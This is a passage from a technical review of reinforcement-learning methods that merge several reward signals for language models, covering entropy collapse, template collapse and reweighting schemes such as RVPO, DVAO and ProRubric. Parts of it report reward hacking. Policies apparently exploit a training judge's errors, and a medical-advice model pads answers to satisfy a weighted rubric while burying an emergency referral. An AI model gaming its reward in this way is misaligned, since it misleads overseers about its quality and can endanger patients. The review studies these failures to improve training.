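Part of the improvement in reward came from this concentration, because training made the model more likely to give good answers that it could already produce. If you sample the same number of responses from the original and trained models and keep the best from each, the gap between the two narrows as that number grows.

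Tomihari traces the growing confidence to the model's internal representations. The model's last layer computes each token's logit from a vector that represents the text so far. These vectors point in similar directions even for unrelated prompts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. If the vectors have equal lengths, a plain gradient step on the last layer that raises a token's logit by 1 on one prompt also raises it by about 0.6 on another. A rewarded opening can therefore spread to prompts where it was never rewarded.

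This doesn't fully explain the narrowing, because a penalty spreads in the same way and lowers the token's logit elsewhere. Tomihari attributes the fall in entropy mainly to high-reward data. After one epoch of training, first-token entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward half of the data and 2.44 for the low-reward half. The halves contain different examples, though, so some of that gap may have existed before training. ArmoRM merges several objectives into one score, but Tomihari did not vary the merging method, so we can't tell from this experiment whether merging contributed.

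### Questions with several correct options

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware Reshaping of Reinforcement Signals for Multi-Answer Reasoning*, studied multiple-choice questions with more than one correct option. One example is about what happened after a boy left the pond where he had been swimming. Drying off, going home and having a bath are all plausible, so the correct response lists all three. The reward is 1 for the exact set, −0.5 for an incomplete set with no wrong options, and −1 for anything else, plus a format reward.

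They argue that GRPO's normalisation makes the policy commit too early to a few answers. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight finds only some of the correct options, the other seven are wrong, and all eight have the right format. The incomplete answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. A complete answer in its place would also get +2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in reward between an incomplete answer and a complete one.

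Their remedy computes the group's mean and standard deviation with larger weights on rollouts in which the policy was uncertain, then gradually returns to ordinary GRPO. They tracked how many distinct answer sets received a positive learning signal. The number fell under both methods, but it stayed higher under the new one for the first 1,500 of 3,000 steps. Early in training, groups of eight samples also covered correct answers more often. Accuracy, which here requires the exact set, improved on both datasets:

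| Model | Questions | GRPO | Reweighted normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Time and events | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General knowledge | 59.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Time and events | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge | 49.2% | 52.4% |

The method probably doesn't work quite as Li and colleagues describe. They say it gives uncertain answers relatively more credit, but all eight rollouts share the same reweighted mean and standard deviation, so two rollouts with equal rewards get equal advantages, however uncertain the policy was about either. The reweighting instead changes the baseline. If uncertain rollouts fail more often than others, the baseline drops, and a middling answer is less likely to fall below it.

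An entropy bonus gave lower and less stable accuracy than reweighting, which kept entropy fairly low. The bonus pushed policy entropy steadily upward, with large spikes late in training, but the added randomness in wording did not help the policy find complete answers.

These questions also only partly test whether a policy can still give any of several legitimate answers. Each question has one correct set, so a perfect policy would give the same set every time. The experiment tests whether a policy stops exploring before it has found the whole set. When a user asks for a drink suggestion, by contrast, tea and coffee can both remain good answers after training.

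### Predicting human disagreement

A model that always gives one answer might still be able to predict that people disagree about it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models what share of annotators would apply a given label. The labels concerned hate speech, three kinds of emotion, and preferences between chatbot responses. The paper compared DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller R1-series models, which represent training with verifiable rewards, with models built from the same base models and trained on human feedback.

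One set of items covered contested cases, where between a third and a half of the annotators held the minority view. The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual shares on these items, across five model sizes and with no examples in the prompt. A gap of 0.2 means the model was off by 20 percentage points.

| Labels | Human feedback, direct answer | Human feedback, reasoning first | R1 series |
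|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The R1 models did worse on all five tasks than the human-feedback models that reasoned before answering. On four of the five, they did better than the same models answering directly, but most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included examples. The R1 models had the smaller error in only 18% of the 50 comparisons on contested items, but in 62% of comparisons on a random sample of items, most of which were less contested.

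None of the averages is good, since a model that always answered "half of them" would be off by at most 0.167 on these items, less than any figure in the table. Both kinds of model therefore overestimate how much people agree.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since it helped the models trained on human feedback, but making the R1 models reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues also read 40 cases in which R1 and its counterpart gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them alike, while the other model's output took account of people's different backgrounds. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and code, where there is one right answer, encourages R1's approach.

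The comparison can't establish that verifiable rewards caused the difference. The four smaller R1 models learned by imitating R1's outputs, not through its reinforcement learning, and R1's own training ended with reward models for helpfulness and safety. The two groups of models also differ in their training data. The study shows that a reasoning model can be good at choosing the majority label but poor at estimating the size of the minority. When the researchers asked for the most likely label and sampled ten answers, the R1 models were more accurate than the others in 62.5% of comparisons.

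### Reasoning that ignores the prompt

Nuance in the second sense means that an answer fits its prompt, and policy entropy doesn't show when answers stop fitting. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents, models that take several actions in an environment and write out their reasoning before each one. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes onto targets, it could write "I should get behind the box and push it toward the target" in many wordings without referring to the layout in front of it. The researchers call this *template collapse*.

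Suppose three policies each respond to four equally likely prompts. The first ignores the prompt and picks one of four stock answers at random. The second has a different answer for each prompt and always gives it. The third uses the same four answers, but half of the time it gives the prompt's own answer and half of the time it picks one of the four at random.

| Policy | Entropy for a given prompt | Mutual information with the prompt | Entropy over all answers |
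|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Own answer for each prompt | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Half and half | 1.55 bits | 0.45 bits | 2 bits |

*Mutual information* measures how much an answer reveals about the prompt that produced it. Write $X$ for the prompt and $Z$ for the reasoning. Then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the entropy over all prompts together, $I(X;Z)$ is the mutual information, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the average entropy for a given prompt. Policy entropy corresponds to the last term. By that measure the first policy looks healthiest, although it is the only one that ignores the prompt completely.

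Wang and colleagues prove that if a policy gives a template answer unrelated to the prompt in a share $\alpha$ of cases, it keeps at most a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the original mutual information. For the half-and-half policy, this limit is 1 bit, and the actual value is less than 0.5 bits.

Real reasoning texts are too long and varied for an exact calculation, so the researchers used an estimate. For each text in a training batch, they computed the probability the policy assigns to it after its own prompt and after each of the other prompts. In the simplest version, the score is the share of texts that are most probable after their own prompt. With eight prompts, reasoning that ignored the prompt would score about 12.5%.

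They trained Qwen2.5-3B on games, maths and other tasks, generally with eight prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. Without any intervention, the estimate fell early in training, before the success rate did. Entropy stayed high or rose, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the collapse. Responses became shorter in all eight settings they examined, including a Sokoban run with their remedy in place, so short reasoning isn't a reliable sign of template collapse.

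Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, while the correlations for entropy were between −0.11 and −0.14. Mutual information is the better indicator, but it leaves most of the variation in success unexplained.

### Why reasoning might become generic

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a weak reward signal. The update for a prompt has one part from the reward and another from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. The reward part is small when reward variance is low, as in the vanishing-gradient result of Razin and colleagues, but the other part doesn't depend on the reward. They argue that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus therefore dominate the update on low-variance prompts and erase the differences between prompts.

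To check this, the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured both parts of the gradient. The reward part grew with the variance, while the other part stayed about the same. They describe the lowest-variance group inconsistently. In one place they say its reward gradients nearly vanish, and in another they say substantial gradients persist but carry almost no useful signal. If the second description is right, noise is a more important cause than the penalty terms.

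The argument also wrongly equates the KL penalty with the entropy bonus. The KL penalty compares the policy's answer to a prompt with the reference model's answer to the same prompt. If the reference model adapts to its prompts, the penalty pulls the policy toward adapting too. Wang and colleagues themselves prove that a policy close enough to its reference model has similar mutual information.

The entropy bonus is a more likely cause. On its own, it would make all tokens equally likely after every prompt, which would reduce mutual information to zero. By the identity above, the change in mutual information is the change in overall entropy minus the change in entropy for a given prompt. If a bonus adds 0.5 bits of entropy for each prompt but only 0.2 bits overall, the policy loses 0.3 bits of mutual information.

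The training curves don't fit this explanation well either. The mutual-information estimates fell sharply in the baseline run but stayed stable in runs where the intervention was entropy or KL regularisation. If the regularisation terms were erasing the differences between prompts, strengthening them should have made the collapse worse.

Two other explanations don't depend on the penalty terms. One is noise, which moves the parameters at random and can damage anything the model has learned, including how to respond to particular prompts. The other follows from the similar internal vectors that Tomihari measured. An update on a prompt with useful reward differences also changes the answers to prompts without them, and the rewards on those prompts give no signal to correct the change.

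An experiment with the game FrozenLake supports the idea that noise plays a role. The player crosses a grid of ice on which moves sometimes go wrong. As the researchers made chance decide the outcome more often, mutual information fell steadily. They say that chance outcomes inflate reward variance, so a worse signal-to-noise ratio can explain the fall, but low variance can't. A simpler explanation may be that detailed planning is of little use when moves rarely have their intended effect.

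### Filtering prompts by reward variance

*RAGEN-2* addresses the problem by training only on prompts whose rollouts earn clearly different rewards. At each step, the method ranks the prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. In one Sokoban experiment, this left an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight. The method needs no extra rollouts, and because the discarded prompts require no gradient calculation, training steps took 26% to 41% less time.

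The table shows the highest success rate Qwen2.5-3B reached during training, before and after adding the filter. MetaMathQA consists of maths questions, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO. DAPO already discards groups with identical rewards, and Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
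|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

Across 40 comparisons, including other model sizes, another model family and versions with image input, the filter raised the peak in 30, lowered it in eight and made no difference in two. Most of the large gains were on the two games. The filter seems to help when prompts differ widely in reward variance. In two Sokoban runs where it helped, the standard deviation of the variances exceeded their mean. In a FrozenLake run where it lowered success by five points, the standard deviation was only 0.33 times the mean, so the filter was discarding prompts nearly as informative as the ones it kept.

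Results for the same game also vary a lot between experiments. With PPO's usual eight prompts and 16 rollouts each, the filtered model peaked on Sokoban at 28.9% in one experiment and 23.6% in another. An unfiltered run with 128 prompts and one rollout each also reached 23.6%. For that game, training on more prompts may help about as much as filtering a few.

### Does low reward variance narrow the policy?

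The filtering experiments provide a rare test of causation, because the researchers chose the reward variance instead of only observing it. In one of them, they ranked the Sokoban prompts at every step, divided them into quarters, and trained a separate model on each quarter:

| Prompts used | Success | Estimated mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
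| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Prompt dependence fell with reward variance, as the theory of template collapse predicts, but entropy did not. The model trained on the lowest-variance prompts had nearly the same entropy as the one trained on the highest-variance prompts.

The entropy result was even clearer in a separate comparison, where the model trained on the half of the prompts with the lowest reward variance had an entropy of 5.31, against 1.47 for the model trained on the other half. The low-variance model's reasoning was also less specific to the prompt (0.47 against 0.89 on the mutual-information estimate), and its success rate was lower (29% against 44%). The setup included a small entropy bonus, which could explain the higher entropy once the reward had little influence.

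This is evidence against the third link in the argument against merging, that a weak signal makes the policy narrower. It is some evidence for the fourth, that nuance is lost, but without entropy collapse as the cause. However, the variance in these experiments differs between prompts under a fixed reward, while merging scores changes the reward. If merging shrank every prompt's variance by the same factor, the prompts would rank in the same order and the filter would keep the same ones.

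The effect on prompt dependence is also less certain than the results from the four quarters suggest. In another experiment, the researchers kept all the prompts but trained only on the highest- and lowest-scoring rollouts for each, which raises the variance. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but the mutual-information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Wang and colleagues suggest that forcing differences on a prompt whose rollouts differ little amplifies noise. If they are right, raising the variance isn't enough to protect prompt dependence. The prompts in the four quarters probably also differed in difficulty, which could affect both success and reasoning.

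In theory, too, low reward variance cannot directly narrow a policy. When a group's rewards are all equal, only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus act on that prompt. The penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model, which usually has higher entropy, and the bonus widens the policy. Any narrowing would have to come from noise, updates on other prompts, or a narrow reference model. Conversely, entropy changed in the random-reward experiments, where rewards varied but carried no information.

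Causation can easily run the other way. Suppose a policy gives one particular response to a prompt with probability $q$, where $q$ is at least one half, and the scorer always gives the same response the same score between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{Var}_y[r(x,y)] \le q(1-q)$$

Reward variance reaches this limit when the most likely response earns one extreme score and all others earn the opposite extreme. When that response has probability $q = 0.99$, most groups of 16 samples contain only copies of it. A narrow policy therefore produces low reward variance under any scoring rule, whether the signals are merged or kept separate.

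Reward variance can also fall when training succeeds. In *RAGEN-2*, more prompts had no reward variance across their rollouts as the policy improved. Low variance late in a training run may simply mean that the policy has learned what it can from these prompts. To show that a compressed reward caused the narrowing, a developer would need to find low variance before entropy fell, and then show that restoring the variance prevented the fall.

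### When the reward itself favours confidence

Some rewards cause entropy collapse directly, whatever their variance. *Two is better than one* studies training that uses only signals from the model itself instead of correct answers. One signal, self-certainty, is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution and the policy's distribution over the next token. It is high when the policy is confident, so it rewards low entropy. The other signal, agreement, is the share of a prompt's rollouts that reach the same final answer.

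The researchers trained models on maths problems with seven rollouts per prompt. Each signal failed in its own way when used alone, and the combination did better:

| Training signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement alone | Entropy rose and responses grew longer |
| Self-certainty alone | Templates of about 100 tokens, with entropy between 0.03 and 0.17 |
| Both, standardised separately | Delayed failure, with the policy degenerating around step 240 |
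| Both, with KL-Cov added | Stable through all 340 steps |

Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with the full method ended training with about 89% of its best accuracy on grade-school maths problems. With either signal alone, accuracy eventually fell to zero.

Combining the signals helped stabilise training because they fail in opposite directions, one widening the policy and the other narrowing it. Standardising them separately kept self-certainty, which has the larger scale, from overwhelming agreement. But these two steps only delayed the failure. The run became stable after the researchers added KL-Cov, applied to the 2% of tokens with the highest covariance. They also used a small KL penalty toward the original model throughout, but it was too weak to prevent the earlier failures.

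This case counts against the argument that merging is to blame. The method still reduces both signals to a single advantage for each rollout, yet the resulting policy kept its abilities longer than policies trained on either signal alone. The outcome depended on which behaviours the rewards favoured and how much influence each reward had.

It also suggests one way a bad merging rule could cause entropy collapse. When the researchers added the two raw signals first and then standardised the total, accuracy was lower, and self-certainty influenced the gradient roughly ten times as much as agreement did. Training on such a total is close to training on self-certainty alone, which led to collapse. The cause would be the imbalance between the rewards, not a loss of variance. With other rewards, the same imbalance could instead favour a signal that raises entropy.

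The agreement reward also shows that causation can run in the reverse direction, with less varied answers lowering the reward variance. Once all seven rollouts for a prompt reach the same answer, each earns the full agreement reward and the reward variance is zero, even if the answer is wrong.

### Experiments that change only the merging rule

The most direct test of the argument would be to train two policies on the same component scores, merged differently for each, while keeping the advantages at the same overall size. It would also involve measuring policy entropy, how much the answers vary and how much they depend on the prompt. None of the experiments discussed here does all of this, so there is no direct evidence that merging rewards makes a policy narrower or its answers more generic.

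Hu and colleagues recorded policy entropy when they compared CorrGRPO with GRPO, so their comparison comes close to testing whether the merged signal is to blame. But CorrGRPO does not restore lost distinctions, and its smaller advantages could explain why entropy fell more slowly than with GRPO.

Li and colleagues changed only a merging rule in one of their experiments, but the outcome they compared was accuracy. Their full method adds a reward for good reasoning, which comes from a model that gives four scores, one for similarity to each of four stronger models. They tried several ways of merging these scores:

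| Merged reasoning reward | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Highest score only | 88.4% |
| Mean of the highest two | 89.2% |
| Mean of the highest three | 88.6% |
| Mean of all four | 86.6% |
| Median | 87.3% |

Averaging all four scores gave the worst result, 2.6 percentage points below the best, or about 12 of the 455 test questions. Averaging may have hidden useful differences, but the result fits equally well with the authors' explanation that the lower scores are noisier. Using only the highest score did slightly worse than averaging two, so some merging seems to have helped.

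The merging rule had a larger effect in the image-captioning experiment by Ye and colleagues, where captions became much shorter when the rewards were summed first. The policy lost nuance in the first sense because its recall fell. Caption length doesn't show whether the policy also became narrower, since short captions can still vary widely.

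## What can be done to keep distinctions in the signal?

Most proposed remedies still give each rollout a single advantage. They change how the scores combine, for example so that good formatting can't cancel out a wrong answer. Two other approaches train on each reward separately, either in turn or through separate policies.

### One class of criteria at a time

Lan and colleagues sort rubric criteria into five classes and train on one class per epoch. The classes are the same for every prompt, but the criteria within them vary. In an accuracy epoch, only the accuracy criteria count toward the reward. In the 17 × 24 example, a correctness epoch would favour rollouts A and B, and a format epoch would favour A and C. The policy would therefore get different feedback on B and C, which tied when the scores were averaged.

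Both methods were used to train Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, with the same number of updates. The models were tested on another 1,000 prompts, and the results were averaged over five seeds.

| Model | Score, weighted sum | Score, alternating | Seconds per step, weighted sum | Seconds per step, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 | 90 |
| 4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 | 120 |
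| 8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 | 140 |
| 14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 | 180 |

Alternating training scored 1.1 to 2.6 points higher (out of 100) and took about half as long, because the judge read only one class of criteria at a time. It also gained about 2 points on a Llama and a Mistral model. The paper gives standard errors of 0.08 to 0.18 points but then lists 1.67 for the largest model (14B), so the uncertainty for that model is unclear.

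Nothing in these results traces the gain to higher reward variance. Lan and colleagues measured variance only on a frozen model, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the advantages the same overall size under both methods. Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They trained the 4B model with smaller judges, then scored it with both the training judge and the larger Qwen3-32B:

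| Training judge | Training judge's score, weighted sum | Training judge's score, alternating | Qwen3-32B's score, weighted sum | Qwen3-32B's score, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Alternating training scored slightly lower with the training judge and slightly higher with the other judge, which suggests that the policy exploits the training judge's errors less. If the higher-variance signal only made the policy learn faster, both scores should have been higher. The main experiment can't test the exploitation explanation, because Qwen3-32B was both the training judge and the test judge.

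The order of the classes also mattered. Before each epoch, Lan and colleagues trained a copy of the policy on each class with a small share of the data, then chose the class whose copy scored best. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, this search brought the 4B model to 0.718, 0.738 and 0.746, compared with an average of 0.712 for five random fixed orders. Every search ended up using each class three times in 15 epochs, so the differences came from the order and not from which rewards the policy saw. Searching with 30% of the data lengthened training by about 30% and needed extra computation for the parallel copies.

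Alternation also changes how much each class counts, because it replaces the rubric's weights between classes with equal training time. If each epoch changed the policy only slightly, the combined effect would be close to adding the standardised class rewards, as GDPO does. GDPO could be applied to Lan and colleagues' five fixed classes, although they say that such methods can't handle rubrics whose criteria vary. Comparing it with alternation would show whether alternation has any benefit beyond rebalancing the classes.

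### Penalising uneven scores

RVPO keeps the criteria together but gives low scores more influence. Where GDPO averages a response's standardised scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_M$, RVPO takes a soft minimum, or softmin:

$$A = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

The sharpness $k$ sets how strongly the lowest scores dominate. As $k$ approaches zero, the result approaches the average, and as $k$ grows, the result approaches the lowest score.

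Suppose one response has unstandardised scores of (1, 1, 1, 0) on four criteria and another scores 0.75 on all four. Both average 0.75, but with $k = 4$ their softmin values are about 0.33 and 0.75. The failed criterion has 95% of the influence on the first response's softmin value, so improving it would help far more than improving any of the others.

When a response's criterion scores differ only slightly, the softmin is approximately their mean minus $k/2$ times their variance. Lan and colleagues want to preserve a different variance, that of the reward across rollouts. Penalising variance across criteria can even increase variance across rollouts. The two responses in the example tie under the mean, so their reward variance is zero, but under the softmin it is 0.043.

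The softmin does not depend on which criterion failed, so rollouts B and C in the 17 × 24 example still tie, as they do under GDPO.

*RVPO* tested the method on 20,000 medical prompts with 5 to 17 criteria each. The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models for 300 steps, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2, and tested them on HealthBench. Each cell shows the average best score during training, then the average final score, over five seeds:

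| Training reward | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| One overall score from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Lowest standardised score | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

RVPO mainly reduced the decline in performance late in training. Its best scores on the two smaller models were only 0.001 above those of the weighted sum. The judge's single overall score also held up well on the 7B model, where it ended slightly above RVPO. The researchers chose $k$ on the 7B model without a separate development set and favoured settings with good final scores, which may exaggerate the late-training advantage at that size. But they used the same settings for the other two sizes, and RVPO finished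 first on both.

In single 7B runs, RVPO did better than GDPO on accuracy, completeness and context awareness but worse on communication and instruction following. In tool calling with two rewards, RVPO learned the format sooner than GDPO but was no more accurate.

However, RVPO is more sensitive than GDPO to judging errors. If a judge wrongly fails one rollout on a criterion and passes the other 15 in its group, that rollout's standardised score on the criterion is −3.87. If the rollout is average on nine other criteria, its combined score is −0.39 under GDPO's mean and −2.72 under RVPO with $k = 2$. In a test that replaced one criterion's verdicts with noise, that criterion had 1.2 times an equal share of the influence under RVPO and 2.1 times under the hard minimum. The rubric's weights also had no effect in RVPO's main experiments, because the researchers applied them before standardising,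 which cancels them.

### Setting a minimum acceptable score

RVPO judges a low score relative to the rest of the group, so a whole group of harmful responses can still contain one with a good safety advantage. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use an absolute threshold instead. They borrow the idea of diminishing returns from economics, where an extra loaf of bread matters more to someone who has none. With the settings they chose, a reward $r$ becomes

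$$u(r) = \begin{cases}\ln(r+1) & \text{if } r > 0\\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0\end{cases}$$

The general version lets developers adjust the threshold, the penalty below it and the curvature above it. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for both. Without the transformation, both total 2. If the developer transforms only the harmlessness score, the totals become 1 and 1.69, so the more harmless response scores higher.

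Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested that version on Gemma 2B. A larger Gemma model compared answers from the model trained on the transformed reward with answers from one trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the model trained on the transformed reward won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness ones. With ties counted as half a win, its harmlessness average was only 61%, which implies that more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

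The stronger penalty for low scores mattered more than the diminishing returns. Without that penalty, helpfulness dropped sharply because the model often avoided answering. But the baseline gave both rewards equal weight, so the experiment doesn't show how much a larger fixed weight on harmlessness would have achieved. The transformation adds almost no computation, but developers have to choose a threshold for each reward, and a given score has to mean the same thing across prompts.

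### Changing the weights during training

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, adjust the weights in every group of rollouts. Summaries of their method disagree about whether it favours rewards with high or low variance. According to the paper's formula, it favours high variance. If reward $k$ has base weight $w_k$, standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and separately standardised advantage $A_k$, the combined advantage is

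$$A_{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,A_k}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_k - \bar r_k)}{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k}$$

The second form follows because $\sigma_k A_k$ is the reward minus its group mean, so the new weights cancel the standardisation. GRPO on the weighted sum has the same numerator but divides by the standard deviation of the sum. DVAO therefore ranks the rollouts in a group in the same order as the weighted sum does, and ties such as the one between B and C remain. Like CorrGRPO, it changes only how strongly each group influences the update.

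DVAO's advantages are never larger than GRPO's. For $K$ equally weighted rewards with equal variances and correlation $r$, the ratio between them is

$$\frac{A_{\text{DVAO}}}{A_{\text{GRPO}}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)r}$$

This is the square root of the fraction of variance that remains after averaging. GRPO's division cancels that contraction, while DVAO keeps it, so groups with conflicting rewards have less influence under DVAO. If smaller advantages were harmful in themselves, DVAO should do worse than GRPO on the weighted sum.

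It did better on maths. Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, in per cent:

| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B within limit | 8B accuracy | 8B within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 90.4 | 33.3 | 94.3 |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 39.9 | 77.8 | 52.6 | 63.5 |
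| GRPO, weighted sum | 39.0 | 96.4 | 46.3 | 98.7 |
| Separate standardisation | 38.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 | 98.8 |
| GDPO | 13.4 | 97.8 | 14.7 | 100.0 |
| DVAO | 42.2 | 99.9 | 47.5 | 99.9 |

DVAO was 3.2 points more accurate than the weighted sum on the smaller model and 1.2 points more accurate on the larger one. A GRPO run with a lower learning rate would help show whether the gain came from smaller updates in general or from giving conflicting groups less influence. DVAO needs no extra rollouts or judge calls.

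The GDPO result is hard to reconcile with earlier work, in which some runs failed without GDPO's final batch step. Here, standardising the signals separately without that step worked normally, while models trained with GDPO became much less accurate than the untrained models.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, instead give more weight to criteria on which the policy still has room to improve. A judge compares rollouts in pairs and scores them on each criterion. The method computes ordinary rewards, then uses them to estimate how well the group's better responses already satisfy criterion $k$, as a share $P_k$ of the maximum score. With base weight $w_k$, the new weight is proportional to

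$$w_k\,(1 - P_k)^2$$

leaving out a small constant. If two criteria start with equal weights and are 90% and 50% satisfied, their new weights are 4% and 96%. The method then recomputes the comparisons and rewards with these weights, using the scores it already has, so the extra cost is negligible.

Focal Reward and GDPO treat nearly satisfied criteria in opposite ways. The next table shows how much passing a pass/fail criterion counts, relative to passing one that half the group passes. It assumes equal base weights and takes $P_k$ to be the pass rate.

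| Pass rate | Weighted sum or DVAO | GDPO | Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 99% | 1 | 5.0 | 0.0004 |

The last row matters for safety because if 99% of responses avoid a dangerous mistake, Focal Reward gives almost no weight to the remaining 1%, unless the developer handles that criterion separately.

Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models on general and scientific prompts and averaged their scores over six benchmarks. A hard gate on critical rules and a reward based on the lowest criterion both did worse than fixed weights:

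| Model | Before training | Hard gate | Lowest score | Better fixed weights | Better Focal Reward version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

Focal Reward gained 1.4 to 2.5 points over the better set of fixed weights. It reportedly won all 18 comparisons of models and benchmarks, but this counts the better of its two versions each time. Its theoretical argument assumes that a criterion's useful signal grows with its room for improvement, which may not hold if the policy rarely or never satisfies a very hard criterion.

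### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

With a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing one criterion by meeting others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested how this affects medical advice. It kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed only how they were combined, so it comes closest of these experiments to testing the merging rule directly.

Coverage is an answer's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the training rubrics, and appropriateness is its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician-written criteria, one of which required not burying the referral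 in a long text.

The incentive was visible before training, when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recalculated the reward. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A simple paraphrase changed the reward by about one point, so the deletion had almost no detectable effect.

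Their remedy, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the response meets all its criteria. If criterion $i$ belongs to group $I_k$ and $q_i$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

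Suppose a group has three independent criteria, and the policy meets each of the two easy ones 90% of the time and the critical one 20% of the time. Raising the critical rate by 10 percentage points raises the chance that the whole group passes by 8.1 points. The same improvement on one easy criterion adds only 1.8 points. Under an equally weighted sum, both improvements would be worth the same.

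ProRubric also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. These results for the 4B model average three seeds:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
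| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. This is good evidence that the merging rule can damage nuance in the second sense, fitting the answer to the person asking. The judge's overall score is also a single number and did about as well as ProRubric, so the result is not evidence against using one number.

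The benefit also did not depend on preserving more information. ProRubric with a single group gives only a pass or a fail, so its signal entropy is at most 1 bit. In about two thirds of its rollout groups, every rollout received the same reward. It still matched the full method on appropriateness, although coverage was slightly lower. None of the successful rewards gives separate credit for each easy criterion.

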